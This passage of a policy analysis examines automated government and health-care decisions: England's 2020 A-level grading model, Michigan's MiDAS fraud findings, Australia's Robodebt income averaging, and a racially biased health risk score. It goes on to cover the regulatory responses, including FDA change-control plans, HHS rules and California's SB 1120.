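| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Class size probably explains much of the difference. In Latin, 72% of schools had groups small enough to receive their teachers' grades, and the share of A* grades was 19 percentage points above the national prediction. In psychology, 8% of schools had groups that small, and the share of A* grades differed from the prediction by 0.2 points. Private schools are more likely to teach small classes, and colleges often teach large ones.

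Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any social or ethnic group. It tested whether the gaps between groups resembled those of 2018 and 2019, a test that a model built to reproduce past results is likely to pass. Group averages would also not reveal a pupil like Amira, whose problem was that she differed from earlier pupils.

### What the reversal did

Scotland withdrew its own model's downgrades on 11 August, two days before England's results came out. England followed after a weekend of protests. Pupils received their school's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher, as *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains. England had therefore returned to human judgement, except that pupils kept the roughly 16,000 grades that the model had raised. The share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from 27.6% under the model to about 38%.

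Universities had already allocated places based on the first results. The admissions service, UCAS, estimated that about 15,000 pupils whose first-choice university had turned them down now met its conditions. The government lifted its limit on student numbers, including for medicine, but universities could not add laboratories and accommodation in two weeks, and some asked students to wait a year.

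The accuracy of the teachers' grades is unknown because there are no exam results to compare them with. The earlier research suggests that they were often a grade too high. In March 2020, officials had worried less about the model than about teachers treating disadvantaged and some ethnic minority pupils unfairly. In *The unconscious bias of standardised grades*, Halfon, the chair of Parliament's Education Committee, raised a similar concern about high-achieving pupils from poor families. Ofqual later found that poorer pupils had been treated fairly, according to Education Business' *Students from poorer families not disadvantaged by summer 2020 grades* (2021).

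That finding is reassuring about social groups, but the June submissions suggest that teachers at different schools applied different standards. The reversal removed the only check on this difference, and a pupil whose school had graded cautiously now competed for university places with pupils whose school had proposed only As and A*s.

### Appeals and threatened lawsuits

In March, Williamson had directed Ofqual to limit appeals to whether the process used the right data and applied it correctly. Ofqual proposed that only the school could appeal, on the pupil's behalf. Amira would have lost an appeal, because her school's past results were accurate and the exam board had followed the formula. She could sit the exam in the autumn, but by then that year's university courses would have begun.

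Pupils who suspected discrimination had a separate route. MPs on the Education Committee found that it was not accessible to everyone, according to The Sunday Post's *Students risk missing out on deserved exam results this summer, MPs warn*. In early August Ofqual let schools argue that their current pupils differed from past ones, which might have helped Amira if her school had taken up her case. Williamson then promised that pupils could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them within hours.

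By then pupils, supported by the campaign groups Foxglove and the Good Law Project, were threatening judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. Foxglove's client, 18-year-old Curtis Parfitt-Ford, argued that Ofqual's legal task was to make sure grades reflected what each pupil knew and could do, and that it had graded schools instead. Williamson's direction was a weak defence, since the law required Ofqual only to have regard to it.

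Parfitt-Ford also argued that the grades were solely automated decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricted. The ICO reported on 14 August that Ofqual said no automated decision-making took place, because teachers and exam board staff were involved in deciding the grades.

Teachers influenced the outcome, since their ranking determined who received the best grade available. But they ranked pupils before the calculation and could not change the resulting grade. Ofqual's answer therefore relied on human involvement in producing the data, whereas human review is usually meant to let someone reject a wrong result. The government reversed course before any court ruled on the point.

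Winning on Article 22 might not have helped pupils much by itself. An exam board employee who reviewed Amira's grade would have needed to see her work, but the boards had collected only a proposed grade and a rank.

### Whether Ofqual could have repaired the model

Ofqual had five months between the cancellation of exams and results day, but only about two months after schools submitted their grades. It tested several models in April and May with help from a panel of experts.

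The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for British statisticians, offered further help. Its vice-president wrote to Ofqual about the statistical problems on 9 April (Witherspoon, 2020, *RSS alerts Ofqual to the statistical issues relating to exam grading*). The society suggested independent statisticians as advisers, and Ofqual asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement. The statisticians did not take part. The society believed the agreement would have stopped them from commenting on the chosen model for years, and says Ofqual never officially answered its objections (Ashby and Witherspoon, *Professor Deborah Ashby OBE and Sharon Witherspoon MBE, RSS to Ed Humpherson*). Ofqual (2020) disputed both the society's reading of the agreement and its account of the correspondence.

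Other outsiders could not test the full method before it took effect. Ofqual published an outline in advance but withheld the precise details until results day so that schools could not work out their grades early, as its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) explains.

A week before the A-level results, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) called on regulators to consider adjusting individual pupils' grades and to allow for uncertainty in teachers' rankings, which are least reliable in the middle of a class. Allowing for this uncertainty would have helped pupils near a grade boundary, but it would have done little for Amira, whose rank was not in doubt.

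Ofqual's technical report describes another possible change that would have given teachers' grades some weight in larger classes too. In Amira's class that weight would have been about 17%. If she was the only pupil with a proposed A*, the predicted number of A*s would have risen from 0.36 to 0.46, still short of one. A larger weight would have helped her, but it would also have rewarded schools that submitted inflated grades.

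Human review of the largest changes looks more promising. Exam boards hire thousands of examiners every summer, and in 2020 those examiners had no papers to mark. At half an hour each, 1,000 examiners could have checked the 25,000 results that fell by two or more grades against coursework and mock exams in two working days, and they would have caught Amira's B. Checking the 256,000 results that fell by one grade would have taken ten times as long, and mock exams differ too much between schools to settle many of them.

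Correcting the algorithm could not have made up for the missing exams. In *Grade Expectations* (2020), Jake Anders and colleagues used machine learning and detailed records of pupils' past results to predict A-level grades. Their predictions were exactly right for about one pupil in four, only slightly better than teachers' predictions. A corrected model could have removed the worst injustices and the advantage given to small classes, but many pupils would still have received a wrong grade with no way to prove it.

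Jon Coles, who ran a large group of schools, told the Covid-19 inquiry that he had warned Williamson of "serious unfairness" to hundreds of thousands of pupils. According to Tes, Coles said the minister thought he might be right but it was too late to act. Williamson did not recall saying this.

### Why people accepted inflated grades

The reversal lowered nobody's grade and applied to everyone at once, so it avoided the problem Huq describes, that reviews mainly help the people who appeal. A pupil wrongly given a B could name the university place they had lost, but the people harmed by too many As were harder to identify, and extra university places reduced the harm. Many pupils also preferred the judgement of a teacher who knew them to a calculation based on other pupils' results. Taylor told MPs in September that it had been a mistake to believe the public would ever accept the model.

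In *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models*, the Office for Statistics Regulation was concerned that public bodies would be less willing to use models because they feared a similar backlash. England relied on teachers' grades again in 2021, without a model to standardise them, and the share of entries with an A or A* reached 44%. Ofqual did not bring results back close to the 2019 level until 2023. Pupils who took A levels that year therefore faced a stricter standard than those who took them in 2021, and an employer could not see this difference from the grades alone.

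## Michigan's fraud findings and Australia's Robodebt

England could go back to teachers' judgment because teachers had their own view of each pupil. Benefit agencies in Michigan and Australia also gave up automated decisions after a scandal, but their staff had often followed the same rules as the software. Both agencies averaged a person's income over a period, treated the average as their actual weekly or fortnightly earnings, and left the person to show otherwise. Caseworkers applying that rule would have made the same mistakes more slowly.

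### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Until August 2015, the software could take a case from the first suspicion to the seizure of a tax refund without human review. MiDAS used fixed branching rules, called "logic trees", rather than statistical predictions. The agency supplied the rules, and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, programmed them.

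*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS made fraud findings. The system compared the wages that employers reported with the benefits that people had claimed. If the two did not match, it sent the person a questionnaire, often just by posting it in an online account and emailing a reminder to log in. People had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper. If they missed the deadline, the rules required a finding that they had deliberately misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the person said that the mistake was unintentional. The program had no means of judging intent, which separates fraud from error.

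MiDAS then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, it sent a bill and arranged for the tax authorities to divert the person's refunds. The agency could take the rest from their wages.

Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS examined old claims, and people who had since found work had little reason to check their unemployment accounts. Kristen Mendyk had moved, and the post office returned several of the agency's letters. The agency still took almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages between 2014 and 2016.

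Silence is evidence of fraud only if dishonest people are more likely than honest people to stay silent. Suppose the software flags 1,000 people, 150 of whom cheated, and half of the cheaters and half of the innocent people never open the message. It then finds 500 people guilty by default, 425 of whom (85%) are innocent. That is the same share as among everyone flagged, so the people who stayed silent were no more likely to have cheated than flagged people in general.

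The original mismatch could also be false. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, while Michigan pays unemployment benefits by the week, and MiDAS could spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. One notice listed Khadija Cole's earnings as exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks, and the agency demanded $4,706 plus a penalty of $18,824. Cole says the identical figures came from averaging, but she admitted fraud in a 2017 bankruptcy settlement, so her case is better evidence of how the calculation worked than of her innocence.

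### What the state's own review found

Michigan later reviewed all fraud findings from this period that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for cases the software decided alone and cases it started and then passed to an investigator.

| | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
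|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software and staff | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The figure of 93% in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) comes from an earlier check of only some of the automated cases.

According to the state, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. MiDAS therefore often identified a real overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud, and that classification triggered the penalty.

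The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that staff caught some errors, but it does not measure how many. Unlike Dane County in its bail trial, Michigan did not assign cases at random, so investigators may have received the cases with stronger evidence. The agency was also reviewing its own work.

"Staff involvement" could mean very little. When MiDAS examined Hyon Pak's old claims, an employee typed in his handwritten answers from two years earlier and opened the cases. About four hours later, the software closed them with findings of fraud. In Mendyk's case, the agency's witness said that an examiner had made the decisions, but the computer log shows that the software completed the final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

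The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement, of which the agency reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Without those cases, the reversal rate was about 20%. The averaging reversals show that the agency had accused people of fraud without evidence of what they earned in the weeks for which they claimed benefits. They do not prove that those people were innocent, because the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures.

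An investigator who carefully followed the averaging rule would have reached the same wrong result as MiDAS. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new. Staff could have caught those errors the first time if their job had included contacting claimants.

The state's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed. But an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made it easier to agree. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too harsh, though that reluctance might have prevented some of the false accusations.

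### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia's Department of Human Services began using a similar method in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme, later known as Robodebt, compared the income people had reported with their tax records. If the two differed and the person did not supply better evidence, the department could divide the income in the tax records evenly across fortnights and calculate a debt from the result.

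In the invented example below, Daniel is out of work for half the year and then finds a job. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight. A person can earn up to A$150 a fortnight without reducing the benefit, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents.

| Each fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel's actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
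| Benefit he received | A$500 | None claimed |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | A$75 | None claimed |

Daniel reported his earnings correctly and owes nothing. His tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore treats A$425 of each benefit payment as an overpayment and produces a debt of 13 × A$425, or A$5,525.

Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. It always errs against people who claim only while they are out of work, because their average income for the year is higher than what they earned while claiming. Ruth's agency counted her wages in the wrong month, whereas averaging gives Daniel wages in fortnights when he earned none.

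An average can still be a sensible way to choose which files to examine. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, objected to treating the average as proof. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called income averaging "without other evidence" a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

Daniel could disprove the debt with old payslips, but a notice in 2016 might concern a job he had left five years earlier. If he could not find the payslips, a caseworker applying the same rule would divide A$26,000 by 26 and get A$1,000 a fortnight again. The caseworker could help only if allowed to drop the debt for lack of evidence, or instructed to ask the employer when Daniel had worked. Better training data would not have helped either, because the scheme did not predict anything.

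Between July 2015 and November 2019, Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people.

### Warnings inside the agencies

Stephen Geskey, the head of the Michigan agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud-finding rules and that nobody acted on his advice. According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2021), it is unclear which director received the advice. Geskey also said he had not checked whether averaging was legal.

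Appeal results were another warning. State auditors found that judges upheld only 8% of the agency's fraud findings on appeal, compared with 21% of its other decisions, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). The other 92% include cases that judges dismissed, changed or sent back, so they were not all findings of innocence. Even so, an agency that loses this often has good reason to examine its rules. Huq's concern that appeals can add errors hardly applies when most of the original findings are wrong. But appeals settled only 4,955 of the period's fraud cases, about 7%.

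Around August 2015, after the system had been running for almost two years, the director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, turned off fully automated fraud findings because employees had told her that it was finding fraud too often. In September the US Department of Labor told her that an automated system was not allowed to make such findings, and she replied that her staff had found no rule against it.

In January and February 2015, before Robodebt began, Australia's Department of Social Services warned the Department of Human Services that averaging would require a change in the law, LSJ reports. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging, and the Royal Commission found the proposal misleading.

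From 2016, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, questioned the legal basis for averaging in rulings. One of them, Terry Carney, issued several such rulings in 2017. The Department of Human Services did not appeal against these rulings or stop averaging. Because it did not appeal, the rulings stayed out of public view. According to The Canberra Times, an appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public.

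### Why the errors were easy to ignore

The department had a financial reason not to appeal. The debts averaged roughly A$4,300 per person, so accepting one loss cost about that much, while losing a public appeal could have endangered the whole A$1.73 billion in debts. The person who won no longer owed the debt, but the department could keep sending everyone else debts calculated from averaged income.

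The summary of the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* explains that the scheme was also a budget measure. Recoveries counted as savings even when the people who paid had owed nothing. Like the lender in the Colorado example, the department stood to lose money by looking for its own errors. The refunds and settlements came years later, so they did little to discourage the officials who designed the scheme.

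Michigan's penalties went into a fund that the unemployment agency itself administered (Gielczyk 2019, *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*). The agency's penalty account balance rose from $3.1 million in 2011 to $154.7 million in 2016, according to the Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group. The state used the money to run the unemployment system and pay for job training, and in one year took $10 million to cover a budget shortfall.

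The League attributes most of this growth to false fraud findings. That is hard to reconcile with the state's review, which led to refunds of $20.8 million, about a seventh of the increase. Penalties on employers also go into the fund, and some of the fraud findings were correct. Rising revenue does not prove that officials kept the rules because they raised money. But more findings brought in more income, and people falsely accused bore the cost until a court intervened.

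### What the courts changed

In *Zynda v. Arwood*, a group of claimants sued Michigan officials in federal court. The 2017 settlement required trained staff to make fraud findings, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency also had to obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, send notices by post as well as email, and wait for any appeal to finish before collecting. The requirement for weekly wage records directly corrected the averaging fault, because trained staff could otherwise have continued to average wages.

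The settlement mainly covered future conduct, so other claimants sued for damages. In *Cahoo*, FAST and CSG argued that automation could not have harmed most of the plaintiffs because human examiners had decided their cases. Judge David Lawson rejected this in 2020, reasoning that employees and software had applied the same logic trees, which required a finding of fraud whenever someone failed to reply. On this reasoning, a person who can only carry out the rule is part of the automated process. European regulators similarly treat a decision as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR when a human reviewer has no real influence on the outcome.

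Holding individual officials liable proved harder. In 2023 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit dismissed the remaining claims against Geskey and Moffet-Massey in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier case clearly established that this was inadequate. The claims against the two contractors were still pending.

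Three men had meanwhile sued the agency itself in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. In July 2022 Michigan's highest court ruled 4–3 that people can sue the state for damages over violations of their constitutional rights if state law offers no other remedy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). It was the first time the court had held this. That October, seven years after the suit began, the state agreed to pay $20 million, as Michigan Public's *State says it will pay $20 million to people wrongly accused* (2022) reported. After the ruling, the state could have to pay damages as well as refunds for future false accusations.

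In Australia, Deanna Amato challenged her averaged debt in the Federal Court. The government conceded in November 2019 that the debt was invalid, and the court made its orders by consent. The same month, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Her public case brought about this change after years of private tribunal rulings had failed to do so.

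A class action settled in 2020 for A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts rather than compensation. A second settlement, in the *Knox* case, provides further compensation. Before Parliament passed a law on these payments in September 2026, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that about 125,000 people would receive compensation free of tax and without losing benefits.

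The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations in July 2023 and referred some of the people involved for further investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published its findings on six of those people in March 2026, 11 years after the scheme began.

### Australia's unfinished law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions and a body with power to monitor them. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government again announced that it would develop a framework, but it has not yet introduced a bill.

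Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, and would generally forbid them to automate decisions that call for discretion, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). It would also give people the power to override the software. Because the government was still consulting on its own plan, it was unlikely to support the bill, according to a news report on Kate Chaney's website (2026).

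Parliament has meanwhile considered more automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that a new NDIS bill would let the minister automate decisions that normally depend on human judgement and would make automated decisions harder to review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported that Parliament passed the bill in August.

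The reforms in the two countries require different things.

| Measure | What it requires | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan's federal settlement | Trained staff make fraud findings | People |
| Michigan's federal settlement | Wage records that match particular weeks | Change to the rule |
| Michigan statute | No fraud finding based only on a mismatch found by computer | People or further evidence |
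| Australian guidance on drafting laws | Express legal authority for software to make a decision | Legal check |
| Australian privacy law, from 10 December 2026 | Disclosure of the kinds of data and decisions involved | Publication |
| Chaney's bill, not passed | Risk assessments and a human power to override | Testing and people |

Michigan's description of its settlement mentions no duty to publish how often fraud findings are wrong. The state published reversal rates in 2017, but only from a single review of old cases. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (techpartner.news, 2026) describes Australia's new privacy duty, which covers the types of decision that software makes but not their accuracy. Under that duty, a person could learn that a program had calculated a debt without learning that most such debts were wrong.

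The legal check is a direct response to Robodebt. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells officials planning new laws to work out early how computers will be used in decisions, and to consult the Attorney-General's Department if the software needs legal authority. This would make it harder to begin another scheme without a legal basis. But the lawyers advised in 2015 that averaging needed a change in the law. If Parliament had made that change, Robodebt could have been lawful and Daniel would still have received a bill for A$5,525.

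An accuracy test would have revealed the fault regardless of the law. Before sending any notices, Australia's department could have averaged the incomes of a few hundred people whose fortnightly earnings it already knew and counted the false debts that resulted. Michigan could have telephoned a sample of the people who had not answered its questionnaires before it treated their silence as fraud.

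## Health care: a biased risk score and changes approved in advance

Michigan and Australia could have found the faults in their automated systems by comparing a sample of results with the truth. In the United States, four researchers made the same kind of comparison for a score used to decide which patients get extra care. The company that made the score then repeated the test and helped design a correction, although no law or court required it to.

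### A score that predicted spending

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan, examined one of the most widely used products.

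The researchers had data that outsiders rarely get: the score's inputs and results, the outcome it was trained to predict, and the patients' later medical records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

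At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. If the score had measured need, the two groups would have been about equally ill. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

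The model did not use race. Its maker had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. They do on average, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as difficulties with transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Patients who see fewer specialists have lower bills, so the model scores them as needing less care.

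The score was a well-calibrated forecast of spending for both groups. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An audit comparing predicted costs with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision would have helped these patients only if the auditor had also asked whether cost was the right thing to predict.

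### Changing what the model predicts

The researchers trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
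| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-scoring group, but that group accounted for less spending. A health system that runs the programme mainly to save money might therefore prefer the biased score. Predicting avoidable cost is a possible compromise, because these programmes work mostly by preventing emergencies.

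Doctors did little to offset the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the figure to 29.2%. Eligibility rules also affected enrolment, so the comparison does not isolate the doctors' judgement. Doctors, like judges, handle one case at a time, so they could hardly have seen the pattern.

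Patients were no better able to notice, because someone the software ranks too low may never learn that the programme exists. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* quotes Obermeyer as saying "no one caught it", including the manufacturer and the hospitals that bought the product.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the test on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers worked on this without pay and planned with the company to include the improvements in a later version. They also offered free help with other health care algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*.

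The 84% figure comes from a test on existing data, not from hospitals using a new score. Journalists identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. In October 2019, New York's health and insurance regulators told UnitedHealth to either show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it. The company had already begun to cooperate by then. Neither the company nor the researchers appear to have published how far the bias fell in actual use, and the company had no general duty to measure it.

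### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer may need permission to correct software that counts as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most such software before sale and generally requires a new application for significant changes. This protects patients from bad updates but also delays improvements. Manufacturers therefore usually lock a model once the FDA has authorised it, even if its accuracy later declines.

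A predetermined change control plan reduces this problem. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan as part of an application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again if it follows the plan. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that the device must remain safe and effective.

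The manufacturer of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease it clears). The manufacturer had to test it on patients whose data was not used in training, and check that it did no worse than the old version in particular groups of patients.

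To see how a plan changes the cost of correction, suppose each update costs $50,000 to test, and a new application adds $100,000 and five months. Suppose also that preparing a plan costs $150,000 before the device goes on sale.

| | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| One update | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Four updates | $600,000 | $350,000 |
| Cost of the next update, once the device is on sale | $150,000 | $50,000 |

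The last row matters most for patients. If a fault costs the manufacturer $80,000 in lost sales, repairing it is worthwhile only with a plan. A plan also gets the repair to patients five months earlier. But a manufacturer that expects to make only one update has no financial reason to write a plan.

Plans cover only foreseen changes. Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change* that the FDA expects a limited number of specific modifications. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan does not allow a device to keep learning by itself or to take on new uses.

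A plan might therefore not have helped with the risk score Obermeyer studied, even if the FDA had regulated it as a device. A typical plan covers retraining on newer data, and newer spending data would have contained the same bias. Correcting the bias required training the model to predict a different outcome, and a manufacturer that saw nothing wrong with predicting cost would have had no reason to list that change in its plan.

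Only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan, according to Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*. They call this a missed opportunity and say that the barriers are still unidentified. Only about 72% of the plans had public information on all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the manufacturer would notify users, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

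Other counts differ. The highest is in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, which reports plans for only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), 15 of them in radiology. But *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found only 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026, including 22 from 2025, which leaves at most 12 for 2024. The FDA's records may explain part of the discrepancy, since its database and its device summaries did not match for nine of the 34.

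The radiology review also found that the public summaries did not describe continuous monitoring or specify what drop in accuracy would trigger retraining. A plan makes it cheaper to fix a known fault, but a manufacturer that does not measure its device's performance may never learn that a fault exists.

### How well regulators can see errors in approved devices

Once a device is on sale, the FDA relies heavily on manufacturers' and hospitals' reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 such reports to a set of 823 AI devices for 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. All of the reports lacked the location of the event, and 73% lacked information on whether the person reporting it was a health professional.

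The lack of reports about most devices is weak evidence that they are safe. A scanner that breaks down produces an event staff can report, but a model that misses slightly more tumours each month may not. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because it is not a reportable event. Babic and colleagues warn that a manufacturer with many reports may be more diligent about reporting.

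Recalls give another partial view. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. The rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. Much of this gap may reflect other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the researchers estimated a first-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, but both estimates were very uncertain.

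AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that about 43% of recalls of AI devices occurred within a year of authorisation, which suggests that better testing before sale would have caught some of the faults. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found lower rates of recalls and reported harm for AI devices than for other devices that took the same route to market. This may be because AI devices are safer or because their errors are harder to notice.

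### The federal rule on patient-care tools

Another federal rule applies to those who use the software. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a section on "patient care decision support tools" to its rules under Section 1557 (Federal Register, 2024). Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that the new section covers paper flowcharts as well as software, including tools used to assess whether treatment is medically necessary.

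Since May 2025, hospitals, insurers and other organisations covered by the rule have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. This resembles the duty to look for bias that Colorado repealed, but it starts from a tool's inputs rather than its effects.

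The score Obermeyer studied excluded race but used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to include it in its search. If the hospital had then checked only how the score treated women and older patients, it would have missed the racial gap. The rule's general ban on discrimination also covers tools that don't use inputs such as race, age or sex, but hospitals have no duty to search for those tools.

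The rule on tools is still in force, but it has weaker support than in 2024. In June 2026 HHS (2026) announced that a federal court had struck down parts of the 2024 regulations concerning gender identity and that the "core protections" remained. The American College of Radiology had already described HHS's enforcement plans as unclear, after the department reorganised and removed several compliance guides from its website.

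Perhaps more important, HHS has since stopped using disparate impact to establish discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers race in federally funded programmes (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a group, whether or not anybody intended it to. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change probably weakens the rule on tools, although the rule's text has not changed. The risk score is a clear example of disparate impact, because the model did not use race and nothing suggests that its maker meant to disadvantage Black patients. If a similar score appeared today, HHS might have little basis for acting against a hospital that used it.

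### What a doctor must review before an insurer refuses

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, instead requires a human decision. An insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

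The law also requires insurers to periodically review and revise the software to make it more accurate, and it lets state regulators inspect the software. But it sets no maximum error rate, does not require insurers to publish what they find, and sets no minimum time for a doctor's review.

Whether a human review means anything can depend on how long the reviewer spends on it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims where the test or treatment did not match the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off on the refusals in batches. Cigna said the process involved no AI, sped up payment for routine claims and took place after patients received their care.

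300,000 reviews take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes each, which is about two months of full-time work for 150 doctors. As in the ride platform example, an insurer has little reason to reduce the number of claims its software wrongly flags if its doctors can approve refusals in batches.
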